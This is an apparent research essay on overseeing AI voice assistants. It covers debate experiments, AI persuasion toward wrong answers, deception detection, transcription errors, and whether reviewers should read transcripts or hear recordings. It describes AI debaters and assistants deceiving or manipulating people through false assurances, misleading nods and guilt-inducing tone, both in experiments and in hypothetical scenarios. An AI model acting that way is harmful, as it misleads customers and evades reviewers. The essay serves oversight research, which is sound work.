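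Lying was easier in the first serious trials with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from the second half of 2019 in which human debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judges read short written statements. In early versions the debaters could write whatever they liked, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

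Barnes and colleagues therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim, with about 250 characters for each side's argument. They also added cross-examination. A debater can put a question to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which does not know what has happened since, and show the answer to the judge. This stops a dishonest debater from using "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one argument and the ice plus the trapped air in another. (Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to go back and replay part of the debate instead.)

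The researchers aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and kept changing the rules to get there. They did not compare these debates with another method. They also ran into a problem they could not fix, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which almost every step is sound and neither side can find the faulty one. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could equally say about a correct argument. This problem does not depend on voices or faces, so a judge would face it in any medium.

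### Two debaters against one adviser

Later experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. This setup simulates a person getting all their information from one unreliable AI.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters typed their arguments and could include short quotations, which the software highlighted if they came from the story. When people argued, many of them competitive student debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, the figures were 78% and 80%.

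One reason for the difference is that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. Because judges usually rejected the AI consultant's wrong answers, debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with stronger AI debaters. Human judges who read arguments with verified quotations were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who had no help. The researchers also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges then became more accurate when they read debates and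 less accurate when they read consultancies. Persuasive skill was therefore less dangerous when both sides had it, at least when it involved choosing evidence and wording.

The other two experiments used real-world topics, on which people may already have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus on Covid-19. These judges assessed claims about the disease using text from GPT-4o, which cited sources, and could ask it questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges whose first answer was right abandoned it about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

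In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the judges the least to check. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about subjects such as supersonic aircraft in turns of up to 100 words, and there was no hidden text for verifying quotations. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

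The 16-point rise makes debate look more effective than it was. The debate group started well below 50%, so people who simply guessed the second time would also have improved. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group, too few to distinguish a final score of 57.6% from guessing. The final gap between debate and consultancy is just as uncertain, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. A larger pool, which adds people who read a debate before discussing it with others, provides better evidence. Judges in that pool were right 61.3% of the time, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

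| | What judges received | What they could check | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Typed text | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Typed text | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Text | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Text | Cited sources | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Text | Only the arguments | 58% | 49% |

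Accuracy was highest where judges could trust the quotations. The questions also differed, so this is only a hint that verified evidence made the difference. It does fit the reasoning behind the cat-and-dog game, that a debater who can produce one undeniable fact has an advantage that doesn't depend on seeming honest.

Every judge in these experiments read text, so there is no direct evidence of how judges would respond to AI debaters with voices or faces. The Kennedy–Nixon debate doesn't provide this evidence either, because it had no correct answer for viewers to find. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they hid each new argument from the judge until both sides had finished. A spoken debate would expose such pauses, which in this case would have helped the judge identify the dishonest debater.

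Style mattered a little even in written debates. Michael and colleagues classified the causes of about 24 mistaken decisions by judges in debates between people. Rhetoric or style had swayed the judge in 8% of them, and the judge had relied on superficial behaviour in 13%, which together make at most five decisions. A much more common cause, at 46%, was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

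### A simple model of delivery

A small model helps to explain why the way debaters sound could matter. Suppose that the honest side's arguments are better than the dishonest side's by an amount Δ. The judge perceives this difference with some error, which follows a bell curve with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The judge chooses the honest side whenever the perceived difference is above zero, so

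chance of being right = Φ(Δ/σ),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. If Δ and σ are both 1, the judge is right 84% of the time.

Now give the debaters voices. One will usually sound a bit more appealing than the other, for reasons unrelated to who is right. Call the spread of this difference τ. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total spread becomes √(σ² + τ²). The dishonest side may also sound better on average, by an amount b, perhaps because it puts on more confidence. Then

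chance of being right = Φ((Δ − b) / √(σ² + τ²)).

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from any experiment:

| Δ = 1 and σ = 1 in every row | Judge is right |
|---|---|
| Arguments alone | 84% |
| Unrelated delivery differences added (τ = 1) | 76% |
| The same, with a delivery advantage of 0.5 for the dishonest side | 64% |
| The same, with a delivery advantage of 0.5 for the honest side | 86% |

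Delivery can change the judge's decision only if it helps one debater more than the other. If a voice makes any speaker seem more thoughtful, as Schroeder and colleagues found for human opponents, both debaters gain equally and the decision does not change. Delivery could also help the judge (last row), for example if a voice faltered when the AI had no good evidence, but nobody has shown that AI voices do this.

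Adding judges would not solve the problem. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes as a remedy for weak judges, and Carro and colleagues got their best human result, 65%, from small groups whose votes they weighted by confidence. In the model, a very large panel of readers would almost always be right because their separate errors cancel out. But if everyone hears the same recording and reacts to the voices in the same way, the delivery error doesn't cancel. With τ at 1, even a million listeners would be right only 84% of the time, or 69% if the dishonest side also had its 0.5 advantage.

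A better remedy would be to swap the two voices and play each version to half the judges. Khan and colleagues took a similar precaution with AI judges, showing them every debate in both orders because they were sensitive to the order of the arguments. Swapping voices would remove the benefit of a pleasant timbre, but not that of a more assured tone if the tone came from the wording.

Speech may also make the arguments themselves harder to judge. Listeners noticed fewer errors than readers in Gaiser and Utz's experiments, and a judge who can't reread a debate may miss a contradiction. In the model, missed errors make Δ smaller, and a fall from 1 to 0.7 lowers accuracy about as much as the unrelated delivery differences did. An experiment on spoken debates would need a slow-text group, like the one in the persuasion test proposed earlier, to separate the effect of the voices from that of the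 pace.

### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

Written arguments also have a delivery, which includes their length and how confident they sound. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted by text with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader, whether human or AI, tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for steering them successfully.

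Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude was arguing for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude did better in both directions, but its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (10 points, against 3 for the right one). The table shows how this affected accuracy:

| | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
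| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid human persuaders | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | – | – | 70.2% |

People were no better off with an adviser who was right half the time than with no adviser. The consultancies in experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues had the same result. Claude was the more influential adviser, but its influence, which came entirely through text, did about as much harm as good.

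A second experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, also found a large drop in accuracy, of 17.5 points compared with people who took the quiz alone. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well be more persuasive.

Liu and colleagues examined whether wording helped explain Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people. It also used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally", which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. The researchers did not vary the wording separately, so these words may accompany something else that persuades people. Still, such words could work much like a confident tone of voice. Debate experiments already limit how much each side can write, and researchers could easily test a similar limit on expressions of certainty.

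Quiz takers became warier, but Claude's deception was still harmful after ten questions. Their compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for the wrong answer and barely changed when it argued for the right one.

### AI judges of human lies

Training by debate would take far more decisions than people have time to make, so AI systems would have to do much of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. If an AI judge could also hear and see the debaters, it would matter whether their demeanour indicated whether they were honest. The closest evidence on this comes from tests on human liars.

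Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested several models on two collections of videos. One contains 121 clips from real trials. The other contains 320 clips of people describing somebody they liked or disliked, and in half of the clips the speaker had been told to lie. Guessing whether the speaker was lying would be right about 50% of the time on either collection.

| | Trial clips | Instructed lies |
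|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, transcript | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2VL, silent video | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2VL, silent video and transcript | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM, audio | 66.9% | 49.1% |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM, audio and transcript | 66.1% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was given labelled examples and the other two models were not, so the fairest comparisons are between results from the same model. Qwen2VL got almost no useful information from the picture and did better on the trial clips when it had the words. The video models also missed or misdescribed movements, reporting "minimal hand gestures" for a woman who was moving her hands a lot.

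The high scores on the trial clips are somewhat suspect, because the collection labels statements as lies or truth according to the trial's outcome, and courts make mistakes. Miah and colleagues trained smaller systems specifically for the task, and sound and picture helped only on the trial clips, where the labels are least reliable. Systems using text, sound and picture reached 83% on those clips but only 60% on the instructed lies, where one trained on text alone reached 68%.

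More recent models are no better at judging lies from text. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, collected 39,200 judgments from four models on 700 written statements and transcripts. The models were right about 54.5% of the time, almost exactly the human average in Bond and DePaulo's review. Giving them research papers on a theory of deception did not make them more accurate, but it had a large effect on their bias towards calling statements true or false. They called 88% of the statements true when given papers on truth-default theory and 32% when given papers on the *verifiability approach*, which looks for details that somebody could check.

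## What a transcript keeps and what it loses

The judges in the debate experiments read exactly what the debaters had written. A reviewer who reads a transcript of a phone call can't be sure it matches what was said, because software transcribed at least half of the conversation.

### From the call to the record

Suppose a telephone company's voice assistant starts to tell a customer, "There is no fee after the first year." The customer hears "There is no fee", interrupts with "Great, cancel it", and misses the rest. In a cascaded voice system, the whole reply exists as text before the synthesiser begins to read it out. If the company saves only that text, its record will include words the customer never heard. If the customer later complained about being charged, a reviewer would see a correct answer and be puzzled by the complaint. The company could prevent this by also logging where the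 synthesiser stopped.

The speech recogniser's transcript of what a customer said can be useful even when it is wrong, because it shows what the language model had to go on. Suppose another customer's first year ends on 30 June, and she asks about leaving in June. If the recogniser writes "July", the model can honestly answer that there is no fee. A better recogniser might later correct the transcript to "June", which would make the assistant look dishonest. Reviewers therefore need the original transcript as well as the corrected one, which shows what the customer asked.

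A speech-to-speech model can answer without producing text, so a speech recogniser may have to transcribe both sides of the conversation from the audio. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a voice model, GPT‑Realtime‑2, and separate models for translation and transcription. When one model talks to the customer and another writes the transcript, both can mishear. If the transcript wrongly has "July", a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the voice model made the same mistake.

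Neither a transcript nor a recording shows what the assistant looked up. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI leaves tracking the model's tool calls (requests to other software, such as a contract database) to the companies that build on its voice service. A log of these calls could show whether the assistant had retrieved the clause about the fee before it answered, which is better evidence of a lie than anything in its tone.

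### How many words come out wrong

Researchers usually measure transcription errors with the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If a speech recogniser turns "there is no fee" into "there is a fee", it has made one substitution in four words, an error rate of 25%. In a 1,000-word call, the same mistake adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, the same as leaving out "please".

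The best current transcription systems make few errors on good recordings. In November 2026, several systems on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had error rates of 1.7% to 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT Transcribe had 3.3%, and two services running Whisper Large v3, an older OpenAI model, had 4.1% and 4.5%. Live transcription can be harder. In a June test by Artificial Analysis (2026), the least accurate live service got 11.9% of words wrong.

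The accuracy of automatic transcription varies with the recording. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems. As of March 2026, the lowest average error rate was 5.42% on clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings.

Transcripts of telephone calls can be much less accurate. *Responsible ASR* (2026) tested openly available speech recognisers, including Whisper, on customer service calls with phone-line sound quality. The recognisers got about 28% of English words wrong, and did worse with customers than with agents, who usually speak from quiet offices. When the agent is an AI, the company may already have its words as text, so the main concern is errors in the customer's half.

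Transcription accuracy also depends on who is speaking. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which five commercial systems had average error rates of 35% for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recordings of Americans all reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.45% of their words wrong, compared with 2.79% for white speakers. The gap in percentage points was far smaller than in 2020, but Black speakers' error rate had gone from about two to about three times that of white speakers. The two studies used different recordings, so this comparison is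 only rough.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, compared systems more consistently by running 16 of them, released between 2021 and 2025, on the same eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap larger than most speakers would experience, but it also shows failures that would be lost in an average. Some accents fared as much as 65 points worse with a newer system than with an older one.

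These differences matter more than they may seem to, because a reviewer's decision can depend on a handful of words. Suppose that ten words in a call are crucial, such as "no", "June" and "£90", and that the recogniser is equally likely to get any word wrong:

| | Word error rate | Chance that at least one of the ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best systems, Artificial Analysis | 2% | 18% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, white speakers | 2.8% | 25% |
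| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, Black speakers | 8.5% | 59% |
| Open models, customer service calls | 28% | 96% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real errors cluster in noisy passages and some words are harder to recognise. But even with the best systems, a reviewer should probably check the recording before deciding a case based on one word.

### Sentences that nobody said

A wrong word often looks odd enough to make a reader suspicious, but an invented sentence may not. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 recordings twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings averaged about ten seconds and came from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The researchers looked for extra words that differed between the two transcripts and, after checking these by hand, found invented text in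 1.4% of the recordings.

One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the transcript added instructions for combining softened butter in a mixing bowl. Koenecke and colleagues considered the invented text harmful in 38% of the transcripts that contained it. Some of these additions described violence, some included made-up names or illnesses, and some imitated a broadcaster or included a link to a website. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%, against 1.2% for other speakers) and in recordings with longer silences.

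When the researchers retried the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. An update to Whisper probably explains most of the improvement. Some was to be expected anyway, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper had already failed, and its failures varied from run to run. Five other companies' recognisers invented nothing on the same recordings, but that selection made the comparison unfair to Whisper. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, examined a larger set of interviews, which they had transcribed in October 2023. They again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of recordings, though they checked only some of the files by hand.

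Newer recognisers from other companies have the problem too, at least when nobody is speaking. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested recognisers on recordings of noise for which the correct transcript was blank. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. A system trained to recognise when it was uncertain produced text for 4.5%.

Researchers have also found ways to make Whisper invent less text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% in text invented from non-speech sounds. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the internal activity of Whisper large-v3 and cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33%. However, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes an earlier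 study that found a rate of only 40.3% for the same model, unmodified. The rate evidently depends a great deal on which sounds researchers choose, so none of these figures shows how often Whisper would invent text in ordinary calls.

The invented text in that earlier study was often an acknowledgement. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I cancel your contract?", and a lorry drives past while the customer is still thinking. If the speech recogniser transcribes the noise as "okay", the transcript shows consent the customer never gave. In a cascaded system, the language model would receive the same "okay" and might cancel the contract.

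Newer transcription systems insert fewer extra words when somebody is speaking. On Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.62 extra words for every 100 spoken, while all five of the newer models that Ginjala and colleagues tested inserted fewer than 3.1. In one case, Whisper transcribed "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens", which a reader would have no reason to question.

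### What the words leave out

Even a transcript with every word right leaves out much of what a customer hears and sees. These examples are invented:

| | In the transcript | In the call |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | "All our contracts don't have a fee." | Stress on "all" and a rising tone at the end make it mean that some contracts do have one. |
| Sarcasm | "Wonderful, another fee." | The customer is annoyed. |
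| Hesitation | "There is no fee." | The assistant says "um" and pauses before "no". |
| Interruption | "There is no fee after the first year." | The customer talks over the last four words. |
| Urgency | "The offer ends tonight." | The assistant speaks quickly and loudly. |
| Affection | "It's good to hear from you again." | The assistant speaks softly, as if to a close friend. |
| An avatar's face | Nothing | The avatar nods when the customer asks, "So it's free?" |

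In the first and last examples, the stress and the nod affect whether the assistant told the truth. Without the stress on "all", the sentence seems to mean that no contract has a fee, so a reader might call a true statement false. The nod gives the customer a false answer but leaves no words for a reviewer to check. Kravtsov and colleagues' avatar can move its head while the user is talking, so a customer could mistake an accidental nod for a yes.

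Speech recognisers are often designed to remove hesitation. According to *WhisperD* (2025), Whisper tends to leave out "uh" and "um", and often gets the next word wrong because it treats the filler as part of that word. Standard tests don't discourage these omissions, since Srivastav and colleagues remove filler words before calculating error rates, so a system that deletes every "um" scores as well as one that keeps them.

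A transcript that leaves out hesitations loses little evidence of lying. People who sound uncertain are only slightly more likely to be lying, and an AI's "um" may be there just to make it sound natural. The omission matters more when judging how a customer understood the answer. A customer who heard "There is, um, no fee" might have checked the contract, but the cleaned transcript looks like a firm assurance.

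Speech can also pressure a listener with words that look neutral in a transcript. Suppose a customer asks to cancel and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to cancel?" On the page, this is a routine confirmation. Now suppose the assistant waits a second before answering, slows down on "sure", lets its pitch fall as if disappointed, and then stays silent for four seconds. The customer may feel that cancelling would let somebody down, and may start giving reasons or apologising to fill the silence.

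A reviewer who compares the transcript with the contract will find nothing wrong, because a question can't be false. Only an experiment could show whether this delivery would keep more customers. But Van Zant and Berger found that people can persuade others by changing how they speak, so the company has reason to test it.

### How developers test and moderate speech

OpenAI reused many of its text-based safety tests when it prepared GPT‑4o's voice for release in 2024. According to the model's system card, OpenAI turned the written prompts into speech, played them to the model and scored only the words of the reply, except in tests of the sound itself, such as whether the model imitated somebody's voice. The model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe answers, and 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio for not refusing harmless requests.

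The model's words were therefore about equally safe in both media. The scores did not count tone, so they can't show whether it made any answer more harmful. The people OpenAI hired to look for weaknesses got the model to repeat false information aloud, and some worried that an emotive voice might make that information more persuasive or harmful.

OpenAI also relied on transcripts to moderate live conversations. An existing text classifier, a program that flags harmful language, checked transcripts of what the user and the model said and could block the model's reply. OpenAI recognised that erotic and violent language might be more evocative when spoken, but it used the same kind of filter on transcripts of users' requests for such language.

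It did build filters for the sound itself. Some blocked music, and another stopped the model from speaking in unapproved voices. In internal tests, the voice filter caught every meaningful deviation. A developer can apparently check sound directly when the fault is easy to define, but a manipulative tone is much harder to define than a change of voice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes tests designed specifically for voice. Some use real recordings from users who agreed to share them, and others use synthetic speech. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is the best possible:

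| | Previous voice model, real recordings | GPT‑Live‑1, real recordings | Previous voice model, synthetic speech | GPT‑Live‑1, synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

OpenAI built the tests with real recordings around cases that the previous models had not handled ideally, which gives the new model an advantage. It still scored slightly lower on emotional reliance, although the difference was not statistically significant. Tone probably matters most in this category, because an affectionate voice could encourage attachment whatever the words are. For the real recordings, OpenAI says it transcribed the user's audio, generated a response and evaluated it, but does not say whether the evaluators heard the response or read it. If they read it, the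 voice could not have affected the score.

GPT‑Live's safety system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. It can redirect or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning or end the call. Reviewers would also need a record of these actions, or they might blame the model for a reply that the safety system cut off. OpenAI's testers also looked for scams and manipulation. OpenAI had measured persuasion for GPT‑4o's voice, but the three categories of severe risk in which it assessed GPT‑Live do not include persuasion.

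The GPT‑Live and GPT‑Realtime‑2 results both compare one voice model with another. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Realtime‑2 scores higher than its predecessor on Big Bench Audio, which tests reasoning, and Audio MultiChallenge, which tests skills such as following instructions and coping when speakers correct themselves. These comparisons don't show whether a model behaves differently in speech than in text.

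Researchers could separate the effects of wording and sound by giving the same model the same requests in typed and spoken form. One group of raters would read all the replies, with the spoken ones transcribed, and a second group would listen to the spoken ones. Because the first group only reads, any difference between its ratings of the typed and spoken replies would come from the words. The effect of sound would be the difference between the two groups' ratings of the spoken replies.

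### Richer transcripts

A transcript can include more than words. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* advertises a time mark for every word, labels that show who is speaking, and a choice of transcription styles. With time marks, a reviewer could see that the customer interrupted straight after "fee". The assistant's question about cancelling might look like this:

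[1.0 s pause] Are you SURE [slower, pitch falls] you want to cancel? [4.0 s silence]

Software can measure everything in these brackets, and anyone with the recording can check it. A label like "[disappointed]" would be an interpretation, and listeners might disagree about it.

Speaker labels can be wrong too. If the customer says "So there's no fee" and the software attributes it to the assistant, the transcript contains a false promise the assistant never made. Artificial Analysis has begun to measure how many words systems assign to the wrong speaker. A company that runs its own assistant can avoid most of these errors by recording the two sides separately.

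The best style depends on what the transcript is for. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a halting sentence. All six preferred the one without fillers, fragments or repetitions, because it best expressed what the speaker had meant. But a doctor diagnosing a speech disorder or a reviewer judging how confident an assistant sounded may need every "um". It is safer to keep the full version and make a clean copy, since nobody can restore the hesitations from the clean one.

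Automatic labels for emotion or tone need more caution. The video models that Miah and colleagues tested sometimes misdescribed even simple movements. A label such as "hesitant" is probably more dependable than "insincere", because listeners in Goupil and colleagues' study judged certainty more consistently than honesty once they suspected deception.

Even a fairly accurate label would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies put pressure on the customer, and that the software correctly flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. Only 14% of its 575 flags would be correct. That might be good enough for choosing which recordings to listen to, but not for deciding that the assistant had behaved badly.

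A company can sometimes record what caused an AI's tone or expression instead of guessing from the audio or video. If the language model sends the synthesiser an instruction such as "sound disappointed", the company can save it with the words. It can also save the 42 numbers that Kravtsov and colleagues' system produces for every frame of the avatar's face. At 25 frames a second, that is 1,050 numbers for each second of video. No reviewer would read them all, but software could search them for a nod when the customer asked, "So it's free?"

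## Should overseers read transcripts by default?

An *overseer* is a person who reviews an AI's conduct in order to approve, correct or stop it. Under a *transcript default*, overseers read transcripts unless they have a stated reason to listen or watch. The argument for this rule has four premises:

1. Sound and picture add little to people's ability to tell honest statements from dishonest ones.
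2. Sound and picture can change what people believe for reasons unrelated to the truth.
3. Developers can tune an AI's delivery separately from the truth of its words.
4. A transcript keeps what an overseer needs.

If all four are true, the telephone company's reviewers lose almost nothing by reading transcripts, and a voice designed to please cannot sway them.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print, though parts of it have prominent supporters. Levine advises interviewers to ignore demeanour, and the judges and legal scholars who distrust it in court would probably accept the first two premises. OpenAI nearly followed the rule in 2024, when it scored most of GPT‑4o's spoken replies on their words alone, mainly for practical reasons. It warned that a transcript might miss some properties of the audio.

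Several researchers who evaluate voice systems have argued against relying on transcripts alone. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, object that safety evaluation of spoken conversations is still "text-centric" and so misses prosody and transcription errors. They built 24,000 spoken dialogues with one unsafe turn each, and had AI models judge them from text, audio or both. The audio contained evidence missing from the text, but adding it helped some models and interfered with others. The unsafe turns had unsafe words as well as a chosen emotion, so we can learn little from these results about harm conveyed only by tone.

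### Human liars, small effects and persuasive text

Almost all the evidence that audio and video add little to lie detection comes from experiments on human liars. A speech-to-speech model might show signs of deception that no human does, but that possibility gives overseers no reason to assume they can hear those signs. Anyone who wants reviewers to listen for lies should first show that people can detect them by ear in that particular system, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the voice.

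Even a small effect of voice or video could matter to a reviewer making many close decisions. A critic could say the danger of being swayed is exaggerated, since video changed opinions by only about 0.1 standard deviations more than a transcript did in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, and *Future You* found no reliable difference between text, voice and avatar. But suppose readers catch 60% of false answers, and a pleasant voice makes every false answer seem 0.1 standard deviations more honest. Listeners with the same threshold would then catch 56%. With an effect of 0.4, about the size of the speaking avatar's advantage in *Whale You Go Green?*, they would catch only 44%.

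These figures are only illustrations, because the experiments measured opinions and shopping choices, and reviewers are more wary than shoppers. If the true effect on reviewers is close to zero, that removes one reason to read transcripts but isn't by itself a reason to listen instead.

The premise about tuning is the easiest to support. For Ivry and Watanabe's dialogues, GPT‑4o wrote each unsafe line and assigned it an emotion, and a separate synthesiser spoke it. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), which tests whether assistants remember how a user sounded, produced speech with particular emotions by giving a synthesiser recordings of actors as examples of each emotion.

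But developers can tune text in the same way. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study persuaded people in writing, apparently through the amount of information it supplied, whether or not it was accurate. A reviewer who reads six long, confident messages about cancellation fees may be as convinced as the customer was.

The best reply is that a reviewer can check a written claim. If the AI says "The fee is waived after twelve months", the reviewer can look in the contract, but no document could confirm or refute a warm tone. Reading protects reviewers only if they check, though. The company could help by having software list the factual claims in each transcript, so that reviewers look them up one by one instead of forming an impression of the whole.

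### Was it true, and what did it do to the listener?

A transcript is roughly enough for an overseer to judge whether a statement was true, if they also have the relevant facts and a record of what the system looked up. It is not enough to find out how the exchange affected the listener, because the overseer also needs to know what the listener heard and saw.

For example, a user tells an AI companion that they are going to bed, and it answers in a small, hurt voice, "Of course. Sleep well." The user may feel guilty and stay for another hour, but a reviewer who read only the transcript would find nothing wrong. According to Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’*, OpenAI was aware of a related risk in 2024 and planned to study emotional reliance and how the model's use of audio "may drive behavior".

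A transcript can also hide how the customer sounded. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) includes a test of whether a voice agent notices when tone changes the meaning of an apparent confirmation, as when "yes, fine" means "no". *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) reports on pairs of scenarios that have the same words but different deliveries, where the right action depends on the delivery. Under its strictest scoring, a system must act correctly on both, so a system that receives only the transcripts, which are identical, cannot pass. Human reviewers who read only transcripts lack the same information. They might approve a cancellation without knowing that the customer was in tears and the assistant should have stopped to ask why.

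Having software listen to the audio might not solve this. Of the 23 systems that could be compared with text-only counterparts, 11 used the audio to act better than the words alone would explain. Only one of the seven commercial real-time agents among them did so.

Recordings and transcripts both leave out what the system did outside the conversation. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked what the agent had done. In one published report, a voice system scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole request exactly right only 33.0% of the time. A telephone assistant could similarly open the contract database, look up the wrong customer and report the result clearly. Reviewers therefore need the log of the system's requests, whether they read or listen.

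Listening also gives a reviewer only a rough idea of how an exchange affected the customer. The reviewer isn't trying to leave a contract, and may have heard the same voice a hundred times that week. The company would learn more by randomly assigning customers to different deliveries of the same words, then comparing how many cancel and how many later regret their decision. Reviewers can help by listening for deliveries worth testing.

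The four premises therefore support a narrower rule than reading transcripts by default. Overseers should normally read transcripts to decide whether an AI's statements were true, and listen to or watch recordings to judge how its delivery may have affected people.

### When recordings catch more

A company with one team of reviewers may still have to choose between transcripts and recordings. In this invented example, some sessions do harm through content, such as a false statement about a fee, and others through delivery, such as a tone that makes a customer feel guilty about leaving. Reviewers with transcripts catch 60% of the content harms and none of the delivery harms. Reviewers with recordings catch 60% of the delivery harms but only 50% of the content harms, because the voice distracts or reassures them.

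Let p be the share of harmful sessions in which the harm comes from delivery. The two methods catch equal numbers when

0.60 × (1 − p) = 0.50 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p

which gives p = 1/7, or about 14%. If delivery causes more than one in seven of the harmful sessions, recordings catch more in total. Otherwise transcripts do.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes them one at a time:

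| Assumption changed | Recordings catch more when delivery causes more than |
|---|---|
| None | 14% of harmful sessions |
| Readers catch 52% of content harms, not 60% | 3% |
| Each delivery harm counts as much as two content harms | 8% |
| Transcripts that mark pauses and stress reveal 20% of delivery harms | 20% |
| Listeners catch 20% of delivery harms, not 60% | 33% |

The 52% in the second row is probably more accurate for lies that the wording doesn't reveal, since people detect human lies about equally well whether they read, listen or watch. A ten-point lead is more plausible for contradictions and other errors that a reader can find by rereading.

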